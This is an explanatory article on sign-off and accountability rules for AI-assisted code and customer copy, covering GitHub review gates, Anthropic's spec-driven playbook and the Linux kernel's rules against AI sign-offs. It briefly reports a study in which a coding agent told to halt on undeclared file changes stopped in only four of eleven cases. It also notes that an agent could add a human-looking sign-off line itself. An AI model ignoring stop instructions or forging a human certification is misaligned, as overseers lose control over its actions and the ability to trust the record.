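# Sign-off rules for AI-assisted work: named owners, verified figures, and accountability for code and customer copy

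## What sign-off rules ask for and why organisations write them

A sign-off rule is a written requirement that a specified person approve a piece of work before anyone uses or releases it. Banks, publishers and engineering firms had such rules long before generative AI. AI systems now draft code, marketing text and business memos in minutes, so organisations have been writing new rules, or extending old ones, to set out what a person must do before anyone relies on the result.

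Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping software raises its monthly price from £20 to £24, but lets existing customers keep the old price until they renew. The change needs new billing code, an email to customers, and an internal memo to the directors on why the increase will pay for itself. A product manager gives all three tasks to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files or running commands. An hour later she has three drafts that read well. But the code may charge existing customers £24 immediately, and the email may promise a refund that the company does not offer. The memo may contain an unsupported claim that 3% of customers will leave.

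### Four rules for one price change

One kind of rule requires a written specification before the agent starts, stating what the company wants, why, and under which constraints. Half a page would be enough here, covering the new price, the start date, the exemption until renewal, and the parts of the billing system that the agent must not change. Whoever reviews the code later can then check it against the specification. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, a research note on responsibility for AI-written software, warns against taking a test's expected results from the generated program, because the test then depends on the program it is meant to check. An agent that misread the exemption could write tests that confirm the misreading, and every test would pass.

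A code review rule requires a person to read the change before it runs for customers. For the email, the company usually names a person as the owner of each claim. The email makes at least three claims, about the price, the date and the exemption.

The memo to the directors needs a list of verified figures. A figure is verified when a named person has traced it to its source or recomputed it, and recorded the check. The entry for the 3% figure would give the checker's name, the customer data used and the date. If nobody can find a source for a number, the memo omits it or labels it as a guess.

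### Submitter, approver and named owner

The submitter puts work forward for approval, including work an AI agent produced at her request. The product manager is therefore the submitter of billing code she did not write and perhaps cannot read. The approver is the person whose approval the rule requires before release. The named owner answers for the work after release.

One person can hold two of these roles. The head of marketing may approve the email and also own its claims, and an engineer may submit a change and answer for it when it is live. Problems arise when the submitter is also the approver, because no second person checks the work. This can happen more easily with AI agents, because the system may list the agent as the author, so the employee who requested the change could approve it as though it were a colleague's. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared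 the documentation of four AI coding tools with the contract terms of seven providers. It found that the code-hosting platform GitHub prevents users from approving changes they asked its own Copilot agent to make.

An approver can take on responsibility for code without relieving the submitter of it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reproduces the policy of the open-source project uv, which tells contributors that they remain responsible for the code they publish and adds that "we are responsible for any code we merge and release".

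Camargo's hypothetical case shows why the roles need separate names. An AI model writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment system, a developer approves the change without reading closely, and a student cannot enrol. Who introduced the fault, who should have caught it and who must restore the service are separate questions that may have different answers, and saying that the team and the model "co-created" the code does not answer any of them.

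### Accountable and liable

In organisations, being accountable for an outcome means having to explain it and answer for it. Farrag and Saber note that writers on governance use a definition from the scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum may question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For the price change, the forum might be the product manager's boss or a meeting held after customers complain.

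Liability, the legal obligation to compensate someone or suffer a penalty, usually falls on the organisation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers unintended harm. Vicarious liability is legal responsibility for another person's wrongs. According to *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool because it is not a person. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs in using the tool. If the product manager carelessly sends out a false price and a customer loses money, the company is the likely defendant, whoever's name is beside the claim. Consumer and product law add further duties.

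Contracts with AI providers also place responsibility on the user. The terms of Cursor, a coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it, and Farrag and Saber note that the "user" in such terms is ordinarily an organisation. A signature inside the company therefore mostly settles who has to explain a mistake, and seldom who pays for it.

The record of a check can still matter in court. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the taskforce expects how thoroughly AI output was checked to be a key theme in arguments about contributory negligence. In these arguments, a court asks how far the injured party's own carelessness added to the loss. A company suing the supplier of a faulty tool would therefore want to show what its staff had checked.

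### How a code change reaches customers

On GitHub, the agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that is held for review. Automated tests run against the proposed change. Farrag and Saber found that, by default, the automated workflows for the Copilot agent's pull requests do not start until someone with permission to change the code clicks a button to allow them.

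A code owner is the person or team a company lists as approver for a given part of the code. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a text file that pairs folders or file types with names. If one line gives the billing folder to the billing lead, GitHub asks her for a review whenever someone opens a finished pull request that changes that folder. If the line lists two people, approval from either is enough. GitHub also advises giving the list itself an owner, since anyone who can edit it can choose the approvers. Listing owners achieves much less if the company doesn't require their approval. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners* warns that any contributor with write access may then approve a change, whether or not they understand billing.

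After approval, someone merges the pull request, and the change joins the main copy of the code. Customers still pay £20 until deployment, when the company puts the merged code onto its live systems. Deployment can have its own approval. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* allows up to six reviewers, only one of whom must approve, and an optional setting stops the person who started the deployment from approving it.

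### What software can enforce

Software can block a change until a particular person approves it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes settings that let a company require a set number of approvals, a code owner's approval and passing tests. Another setting cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards, which matters when an AI agent keeps editing. However, administrators are exempt by default, both when merging and when deploying, and a required test counts as passed if the system skipped it.

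Farrag and Saber examined eighteen checking mechanisms across the four tools and GitHub's own controls. Fifteen block work until the check happens, but for thirteen of those, the vendor's own documentation describes a way to leave the mechanism off, turn it off or bypass it. They studied only documentation, so their findings don't show how often teams do any of this.

Even a gate that nobody can bypass "compels a click, not a demonstrated judgement", as Farrag and Saber put it. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but has no field for whether the review approved the change or what the reviewer assessed. Farrag and Saber found no tool at any of the nine steps from task to deployment whose documentation mentions a record showing that the check required by the provider's terms had taken place.

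The other rules depend more on a person's word. A form can reject a pull request that has no specification attached, but it can't easily detect whether the agent wrote the specification afterwards to fit its code. A mailing system can hold an email until the head of marketing approves it, but only she knows whether she compared the refund promise with the refund policy. A script can recompute the 3%, but somebody still has to vouch that the calculation used the right customers.

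### Two purposes of a signature

Requiring a signature can make someone check the work closely enough to catch an error. It can also settle in advance who answers for an error that gets through. Either can easily happen without the other. If the billing lead approves the code unread, the company knows whom to ask, but existing customers still pay £24. If a colleague from customer support happens to see the email and spots the false refund promise, the error is caught without a signature.

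Cursor sells an AI agent that can itself approve pull requests below a risk level that a person set earlier. The agent may well catch errors, but no person has judged the particular change. Farrag and Saber also found that the documented record does not distinguish the agent's approval from a person's.

The evidence that review catches errors is mixed, and most of it predates coding agents. Farrag and Saber cite Bacchelli and Bird, who sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14% concerned defects and 29% concerned improvements to the code. Review can still be worthwhile when few comments concern defects, since one comment about the renewal exemption could save a great deal of money. Farrag and Saber also cite McIntosh and colleagues, who found that in three open-source projects, components whose changes drew little reviewer participation had more defects after release. That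 fits the idea that attention helps, though neglected components may differ in other ways. AI drafts add the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

Software teams have for years used code review to spread and reinforce responsibility, according to *Quo Vadis, Code Review* (2025), a study of how developers expect the practice to change. Its respondents expected more automation but still insisted on human oversight, some citing legal exposure. People also seem willing to sign off on AI-assisted work. Camargo cites an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt the code was less theirs as the AI contributed more, but their willingness to accept accountability for it stayed fairly stable.

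That willingness is convenient for an employer, but it risks creating what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", where people blame the nearest human for a failure that person had little control over. An approver with forty pull requests to clear in a morning is in that position, because she is formally responsible for the code but her review will catch few of its errors.

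### What current company policies contain

Organisations write these rules partly because staff were already using AI without any. A content strategist quoted in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) saw "no oversight" of its use, and another worker linked the lack of guidelines to quality problems such as accidental plagiarism. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, argues that unclear rules make some developers too timid and others too free with unvetted tools. It recommends sorting uses into prohibited, permitted with guardrails, and allowed. Managers also worry about junior staff. The head of one small education company said some of them took the chatbot's answers too much for granted (Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues, *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, 2025).

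Judging by *AI Usage Policies Revisited*, an overview by the law firm Morgan Lewis, a typical policy lists approved tools, restricts what data staff may enter, and sets out when they must disclose that they used AI. Many policies also require a person to verify the output and document the review, and make the user ultimately responsible for the content. More specific advice for law firms comes from the Professional Liability Fund, which insures Oregon's lawyers against malpractice claims. Its *Generative AI Policy Development Guidelines for Law Firms* (2026) recommends stating who reviews AI output, at what stage and how, and considering a second review by a supervisor when the stakes are high. The fund's *Sample Generative AI Policy for Law Firms* also requires staff to document how AI contributed to client-facing work.

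In practice, the rules are often informal and brief. Of the 11 software organisations that Khojah and colleagues studied, three reported a formal policy document and one had put its policy into the chatbot's terms of use. Most of the rest shared the rules by word of mouth, email or company-wide announcement, sometimes as a single line about not sharing confidential information. Most still stressed checking AI output with the same tests and inspections as any other code.

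Open-source projects publish their rules, which makes the rules easier to count. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies, mostly from popular projects. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as review or testing, and 43.4% expressly hold the human contributor accountable. Nearly all the policies cover code, but only 42.3% address AI-written communication. These projects deal largely with outside contributors, many of them strangers, so the percentages may not apply to companies and their employees.

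The law firm's overview and the open-source count both focus on what happens after a draft exists. Morgan Lewis's outline of a typical policy does not list a written specification before the work starts.

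## A written specification before the AI starts: Anthropic's development playbook

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends writing a specification before any code. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* is a guide for companies that build software with Claude. SDLC stands for software development lifecycle, the route from an idea to running software. The playbook is undated, but *Implementing the Anthropic AI-Native SDLC Playbook* (Boguslavski, 2026) described it on 28 August as just published.

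The first three of the playbook's six stages each produce a text file: intent.md, then spec.md, then plan.md. Someone commits each file to the company's version-control system, which records the author and time. A person must accept each file before the next step begins. At first someone starts that step by hand, and later it starts automatically when the file is accepted. Anthropic sells the tool that drafts the three files, so the playbook is partly marketing, and it gives no results from companies that have followed it.

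### intent.md: what someone wants, and why

Anyone in the company can start the chain. In the playbook's example, J. Ortiz works in claims operations, and customers keep phoning to ask where their claims are. Ortiz describes the problem to Claude in ordinary language, and Claude asks the questions an analyst would ask about scope, users, constraints and success criteria. Claude then writes the file from the company's template, and Ortiz corrects anything Claude misunderstood.

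The template covers the problem, the proposed outcome, the affected users and systems, the constraints and any open questions. Ortiz wants customers to see their claim's status, next step and expected date in the online portal. The constraints are that the portal session must hold no new personal data and customers must use the existing login. Whether outside loss adjusters also need access is still an open question. According to the file, claims handlers spend roughly a third of their call time on status queries. That figure is the business case for the project, but it has no source beside it and the template has no field for one.

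The product owner, who decides what the product should do, accepts intent.md by merging it or rejects it by closing the review. Acceptance starts the requirements and design work. Anthropic's playbook is inconsistent about when the file is committed. In one passage, the product owner corrects it before anyone commits it, but in the numbered steps the originator commits it and the product owner picks it up afterwards. A company copying the process should choose one order, so that people know whether a committed intent.md is an approved request or a proposal.

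### spec.md: requirements and design

Claude also writes the specification. The product owner gives Claude the accepted intent.md in a session loaded with "skills", files that contain the company's policies on brand, security, compliance and user experience. Anthropic's sample prompt asks for a requirements and design document that engineers can work from, with a clear description of any concerns, especially where policies conflict. The prompt doesn't include a fixed list of contents for the document.

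The product owner then checks whether the specification solves the stated problem and whether it answers the open questions or carries them forward. Each flagged concern goes to the owner of the relevant policy before engineers see the document. The product owner decides whether to build, consulting a technical lead on higher-risk work, and planning starts once the specification is accepted. The playbook does not include the spec.md for the claims page, so it does not show what the product owner decided about loss adjusters.

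### plan.md and plan mode

An engineer then opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in plan mode. There, Claude can read the company's code but cannot edit any file until the engineer accepts a plan. The engineer supplies intent.md and spec.md and asks which files will change, in what order, and which tests will prove the change works. Anthropic advises also asking what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected. The plan is ready when an engineer who never saw the conversation could build from it alone.

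The plan for the claims page names three files: a new portal panel, the server code that supplies the status, and a set of tests. Claude will add the server code behind the existing login, build the panel, then link it into the portal's menu. The one risk listed is that the claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the panel must cache, or temporarily store, the answers. As proof, tests will cover the four possible claim states, and a screenshot must match the approved design.

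The plan leaves out two things Ortiz asked for. It includes the existing login, but it doesn't mention the ban on new personal data or include a test for it, and a cache is one place where such data could end up. It also omits loss adjusters. The unprinted specification may cover both points, and this is only a short illustration, but an engineer who checked the code against plan.md alone would miss them.

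Once the engineer accepts the plan, Claude can start editing. In auto mode, it applies each change without asking again. Engineers approve their own routine plans, while higher-risk plans go to a technical lead or architect. Similarly, the product owner prompts Claude for the specification and then accepts it. For routine work, a second person might not look at either document until code review.

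Plan mode guarantees that the AI makes no edits until the engineer accepts the plan. It can't detect whether the engineer read the plan, and it applies only to sessions that someone starts in plan mode.

### Comparing the code with the plan

When the code reaches a pull request, Claude reviews it for bugs, security problems, and compliance with spec.md, plan.md and the company's design principles. A person still has to approve the merge. Anthropic also suggests a separate agent that runs the application and reports any behaviour that differs from the plan, without fixing it.

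Because the plan lists files, part of the comparison is a mechanical check for changed files that aren't on the list. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a similar check in nine pieces of their own work with Claude Code. The coordinating agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. It had been instructed to stop every time but stopped in only four of those cases. A company that wants a mismatch to halt the work should probably not leave that decision to the agent.

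A matching list of files is also weak evidence that the code behaves correctly. The AI could change exactly the three files in the claims plan and still write code that shows one customer another customer's claim.

Another rule in the playbook is to update plan.md in the same commit when the code departs from the plan. This keeps the plan accurate, but the finished code may then match a version of the plan that nobody accepted. A reviewer has to look up the earlier version in the file's history to find out what the engineer agreed to.

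### What the proposed measures would reveal

Anthropic proposes metrics for each stage, mostly drawn from file histories and pull-request records. They are easy to collect, but the results for several of them could have more than one explanation.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first conversation to committed intent.md | Whether ideas still wait for someone to write them up | Whether the idea is any good; the file history also doesn't show when the conversation began |
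| Share of intent.md files that the product owner accepts | Whether staff propose things the company wants | Whether the product owner is too lenient |
| Changes to intent.md after the first spec.md | Late doubts about the goal itself | Doubts that nobody wrote down |
| Time from intent.md to spec.md | Whether design work has become faster | Whether anyone read the specification carefully |
| Changes to spec.md after the first plan.md | Requirements that turned out to be wrong or missing | Gaps found earlier, during planning, and gaps fixed only in the code |
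| Share of changes that merge from the first attempt | Whether the plan gave Claude enough to work from | Faults that the code review missed |
| Rework cycles per change | How much correction the work needed | Whether the plan, the code or a change of mind caused it |
| How often merged code matches plan.md | Whether the work stayed within the agreed scope | Plans that someone revised to fit the code |

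The number of late changes to spec.md is the most interesting of these. If someone realises during building that loss adjusters do need access, the count goes up by one, and the company learns that it left a question open too long. The count also goes up by one when someone corrects a typo. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the specification was right or that everyone stopped using it.

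Public projects suggest that disuse is a real possibility. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examined 266 active and popular code repositories and found that 81.5% of specification files had a single recorded commit. Such projects would score very well on Anthropic's measure. Yet most interviewees reported that code and specifications diverged, and one described code changing while "the spec will be left alone". The commit figure probably understates revision, since renaming a file or combining commits hides earlier edits.

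None of the measures in the table counts faults that reach customers. Anthropic proposes such counts for its later stages. A company would have to link them to individual specifications to learn whether better specifications led to fewer faults.

### Spec Kit, Kiro and an insurer's rule

Other companies have published similar sequences. GitHub's open-source toolkit, Spec Kit, goes from specification to plan to task list to code, while Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, separates requirements, design and tasks. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Kiro keeps one specification per feature and updates it as requirements change, whereas Spec Kit lets each team decide whether to update old specifications or keep them as a record.

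*An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, from the US insurer GEICO, takes a stronger position. It treats the specification as the production artefact, which staff review and maintain as carefully as code, and the code as "generated output". On that view, a developer who corrects the code but not the specification has not finished the work.

### Do specifications improve AI-written code?

Onagh and Nayebi (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They recruited 72 people who had taken courses in writing requirements and gave each a small Python task to complete with ChatGPT-4o, such as suggesting free meeting slots. One group of 24 could start prompting immediately. A second group first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group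 filled in a longer template covering rules that must always hold, behaviour the program must never show, edge cases, and how to choose between equally valid results.

The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on every program. Programs written without a specification failed 21.5 tests on average. The short template lowered the average only slightly, to 19.7, while the longer one lowered it to 11.4. Just one of the 72 programs passed every test.

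The raw difference between the groups is large and statistically significant. In an adjusted model, the longer template still roughly halved the expected failures, but the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The longer template also included questions about the kinds of rule that the hidden tests checked, so it may have steered people towards those rules. The tasks were small, and ChatGPT-4o is well behind the models available by late 2026. A company shouldn't expect its failures to halve, but the gap between the two templates is useful evidence about what to write down.

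Anthropic's intent.md template looks more like the short one. It has a place for constraints but none for edge cases or things that must never happen. For the £20 to £24 price change, the most valuable line in the specification might be "no existing customer pays £24 before renewal", which a reviewer can turn into a test.

The specification also affected how participants judged their own programs. Those without one overestimated their program's pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those with the longer template underestimated theirs by about 22. For an approver, underestimating is the less harmful error because overestimating can lead them to sign off on bad code.

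Benchmark results also suggest that specifications help, though less clearly. *CodeSpec* (2026) tested a system built around executable specifications, which a computer can run as checks, on 200 programming tasks. The system passed 49.9% of tests, against 41.1% for Claude Code running the same model, at an average cost of 16 cents a task instead of 10. Another system, RTADev, passed 46.1% at 15 cents. These systems also differ in other ways, so the specifications may account for only part of the gain.

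Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specifications in 114 open-source repositories. In the highest-scoring third, 11.8% of commits fixed bugs, compared with 20.4% in the lowest-scoring third. But the highest-scoring third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the lowest, and larger teams may do many things better. Results for the density of bugs and security weaknesses were mixed, and the researchers treat the associations as ideas to test.

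In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, people worked out the specification before they prompted the model, and the researchers attribute the effect to that whole process, including the thinking. Anthropic has Claude write the documents, so the benefit depends on how hard the person correcting them thinks. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student software projects, found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification, the shortest being "you can write the spec". Agarwal and colleagues interviewed tool users and found that most read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. An agent's misreading can then enter the specification as well as the code and the tests.

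### When a prototype is the better start

In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (June 2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code and its sister product Claude Cowork, describes a quite different way of planning. When she joined, the Claude Code team wrote a six-month roadmap that was out of date by month three. The team has since moved its planning from design documents to prototypes and discussion in pull requests. It builds something, gives it to many users inside the company and acts on their feedback.

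Fung doesn't mention whether her engineers still use plan mode, and a plan written minutes before the code would fit her account. She disagrees with the playbook about the earlier documents, which settle requirements and design before anyone has used a working version. Her team has an unusual advantage because everyone on it uses Claude Code, so a prototype reaches real users within the company and a bad one mostly annoys colleagues. An insurer can't rely on its staff to test software in the same way, because they can't stand in for customers waiting on a claim.

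The people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed were similarly selective. They commonly skipped specifications for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts, and one said there was no time for them during an urgent repair. Some built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. Others decided whether to write a specification based on how serious a failure would be. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications took about twice as long as prompting directly and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. After months of use, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

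A prototype is more useful than a specification when the company is unsure what people want. For the claims page, a mock-up with invented claims could show within days whether an expected date stops customers phoning, which a written specification could not. The mock-up would be unlikely to expose a leak of personal data or a failure above 50 requests a second. A specification is worth writing when the company already knows the rule and a demonstration could look fine while breaking it. With the new billing code, for example, the screen would show £24 correctly while existing customers paid too much.

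Many projects need both a prototype and a specification. A team can test the prototype on invented data, then write the specification from what it learned before building the version that customers will use. A company needs to agree when a specification becomes compulsory. None of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed described a team-level rule for this. Each set their own threshold, so a developer who regards a price change as a one-line edit could skip the specification without breaking any rule.

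## The Linux kernel: only a person may sign

Developers must sign every change to the Linux kernel, even a one-line fix. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and every Android phone. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. A maintainer, the person in charge of one part of the code, reviews each patch and passes it up towards Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still merges the final result.

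### What the signature certifies

The signature is a line at the end of the patch's description with "Signed-off-by:" and the signer's name and email address. The submitter certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) by adding this line. The DCO is a short statement that the project adopted in 2004, when the software company SCO was suing IBM and claiming that Linux contained its code.

The signer must certify one of three things: that she created the contribution, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the licence named in the file; that she based it on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence; or that someone who certified the same things gave it to her and she is passing it on unchanged. She also accepts that the contribution and her sign-off will stay on the public record.

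Signing a patch certifies the right to submit it, not its quality, so someone could honestly sign a faulty patch. Kernel developers use a different line, Reviewed-by, to record that a person examined the code. Patches usually collect several signatures, because each maintainer who passes one on adds their own. The project therefore has a list of the people who handled the code, which would help if another company claimed to own it.

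AI makes the certificate harder to sign with confidence. A model can reproduce part of its training data almost word for word, and the person who asked for the code usually can't tell. The certificate qualifies its clause about earlier work with "best of my knowledge", but not its clause about the signer's own creation. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported in 2025 that many developers worried about the copyright status of AI-generated code and a repeat of the SCO lawsuit. Maintainers would have to decide what to accept long before the courts settled the copyright question.

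### The rules for AI assistants

*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, sets rules for AI tools and the people who use them. The original version requires AI tools to follow the same development process, coding style and submission guide as everyone else. Its licensing rules require all code to be compatible with version 2 of the GPL, the kernel's licence, under which anyone who distributes a modified version must share the source code. Contributors must also use the standard licence labels.

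The section on signatures has the strictest wording. AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter has four duties:

- review all the AI-generated code
- make sure it complies with the licensing requirements
- add their own Signed-off-by line
- take full responsibility for the contribution.

The duties to review the code and take full responsibility for it go well beyond the DCO, and the signature doesn't show whether the submitter met them.

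The ban on AI signatures also depends on cooperation. Git, the version-control program that kernel developers use, adds the sign-off line when someone includes "-s" in the command that records a change, and takes the name from the user's settings. An agent with permission to run commands could use the same option, and the line would look exactly like one the user had added.

The original document ended with a section on attribution. Contributions "should" include an Assisted-by line in this format:

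```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The optional tools at the end are specialised analysis programs, and contributors leave out everyday ones such as text editors. Bommarito (2026), in *[PATCH] checkpatch*, used the line in a patch about the line itself. Checkpatch is a script that looks for formatting mistakes in patches. Michael Bommarito changed it to accept Assisted-by lines, which don't contain the name and email address it would otherwise look for. Without the explanation, his email address and the list of people he copied in, the message looks like this:

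```
checkpatch: recognize Assisted-by: tag

[explanation of the change]

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6
Assisted-by: Codex:gpt-5-4
Signed-off-by: Michael Bommarito
```

He used two AI tools, but only he signed.

### From the 2025 summit to Linux 7.0

In 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin first tried to disclose AI help with an existing line, Co-developed-by. This was awkward because the kernel's rules require a co-developer to sign the patch too. According to LWN, the attempt amused the senior maintainer Andrew Morton, and two other developers suggested a new Assisted-by line.

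Leading kernel developers discussed AI at their Maintainers Summit later that year. Levin promised to put the rules in writing but did not commit to enforcing them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. In December, Levin's *[PATCH] README* proposed adding a text to the README file, which introduces newcomers to the kernel's code. He described the text as the consensus reached at the summit.

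Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, expected the AI instructions to eventually dominate a file meant for humans. He suggested putting them in a separate document, with a pointer to it in the README. Levin rewrote the patch that way, and Corbet promised to apply it if nobody objected. About two weeks later he reported, "Nobody screamed ... applied, thanks." Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and it came out with Linux 7.0.

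Silence on a busy mailing list is weak evidence of agreement. Developers began to object to the Assisted-by line once they had to use it.

### The dispute over Assisted-by

The project initially made the disclosure rule stricter. A spring 2026 patch, *Add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, added the rule to the general submission guide. Under the patch, contributors who used an advanced coding tool "need to" acknowledge it, and failure to do so "may impede the acceptance of your work".

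In July, the maintainer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", short for large language model. He argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the change but was nervous about applying it without a consensus. He noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting Assisted-by lines from patches before accepting them. The developer Konstantin Ryabitsev had been trying out a version that recorded what the AI did, such as design or tests, which would probably have helped reviewers more than the model's name.

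Jeff Layton went further with a July patch that would have removed the requirement entirely. He considered the resulting data unreliable and couldn't see why the project was collecting it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted to keep the line so he would know when a patch needed a different kind of review. He didn't care about the statistics or which model a person had used. Kroah-Hartman wrote that he could always ask a submitter who seemed to be hiding AI use, and if they lied, "that's on them". But a participant in the mailing-list discussion of Brauner's proposal pointed out that maintainers could not enforce the rule, because a submitter can deny using AI and even obvious signs of it in a patch are not definite proof.

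By August, the document included Brauner's shorter line, "Assisted-by: LLM". In October, the Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the requirement altogether, according to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), a Russian news report. Levin, who had written the original rule, proposed the patch to remove it.

His evidence was a count of 18,533 changes in the next kernel version, Linux 7.3. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% had an Assisted-by line, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it, so reviewers could learn very little from a missing line. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal.

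Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, still objected. He accepted that some people would cheat, but thought the project should state clearly what it expected of them. Torvalds replied that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using particular tools, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers too. He thought developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. Much of this was irrelevant, because the Assisted-by rule did not ban anything.

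On 15 October, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described the removal as all but certain. By early November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned the line. The ban on AI signatures and the submitter's four duties have not changed.

| Version of the document | Ban on AI signatures and four duties | Assisted-by line | Procedure for finding bugs |
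|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 and 7.1 | Yes | Names the tool and model | No |
| August 2026 | Yes | "LLM" only | Yes |
| Early November 2026 | Yes | Removed | Yes |

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's report that this information should go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. During review, this gives Kroah-Hartman the signal he asked for, but developers who later read the code's history may not see it.

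LPAR objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a serious defect. That is a loss in principle, but with so many lines missing, people couldn't reliably tell from the history anyway. The blog also predicts that the GPL will become unenforceable in the US if nobody can separate human work from AI output, which has no copyright there. This seems too strong, since the official guidance it quotes is about applications to register copyright. Still, a company that expects to defend its ownership of code has a reason to record which parts are AI output, even if its reviewers don't need to know.

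### What maintainers can still check

A companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors to say which tools they used, which parts of the work the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. The guidelines don't cover minor help such as spelling corrections and automatic completion of names.

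Submitters must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. Maintainers can also ask for extra tests or a fuller explanation, review the patches after human-written ones, or treat them like any other contribution.

A maintainer can test a submitter's understanding more easily than she can find out whether they used AI. She can ask why a function releases memory at one point and not another, and judge the answer. The test isn't foolproof, because a submitter could paste the question into a chatbot and send back the reply. It also takes the maintainer's time, which these guidelines are partly meant to protect.

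By August, the Linux kernel documentation included a newer procedure for finding and fixing bugs that puts more of the work on the AI assistant. The assistant must first read the process documents in full instead of searching them for keywords. For any bug that isn't trivial, it must try to build a reproducer, a small program or sequence of steps that triggers the fault. The assistant must stop if the bug turns out not to be real.

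Otherwise it must write a fix, compile it and check that it works. It must then describe the problem and the solution without adding a signature, identify the right maintainers, and disclose anything it couldn't build, test or reproduce. The document requires this because maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes.

The assistant "must never send anything itself", so the person who will answer for the report must at least send it. The procedure also gives that person a reproducer to examine. If it crashes the old kernel but not the repaired one, that is much better evidence than a signature, though it shows little about whether the fix breaks something else. Like the ban on signing, these instructions only work if the AI reads and follows them or the person notices that it hasn't.

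### How common such rules are

Two surveys of published policies suggest that most open-source projects have not banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, contrary to what Posch writes. For their May 2026 survey, Hora and Robbes started with the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. Each repository needed at least 100 commits, including one in 2026, and could not be a copy of another project.

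The researchers searched contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" and "generative AI", then read the 158 matches and discarded 45 that weren't policies on contributions. They also looked for files with names such as AI_POLICY.md. The two searches produced 118 policies. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a human in the loop, meaning someone who reviews and understands the work.

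For the larger September survey, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora and colleagues doubled the starting list to 2,000 repositories. They also searched the instruction files that projects write for AI agents. They found 245 policies this way and added 36 from well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, for a total of 281. Each researcher classified a third of them. Two researchers independently classified a random sample of 30 and agreed on 90% of the judgements.

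The share requiring high human involvement, 67.3%, is lower than the 74% in May. The September survey covered more projects and sorted human involvement into high, medium and low, where the earlier one had a single category, so the lower figure doesn't show that projects relaxed their rules over the summer.

Only 122 policies, or 43.4%, hold the contributor accountable, and the rest don't address accountability. Since 189 require high human involvement, at least 67 require a person to check the work without specifying who is accountable for the result. The kernel's document covers both checking and accountability.

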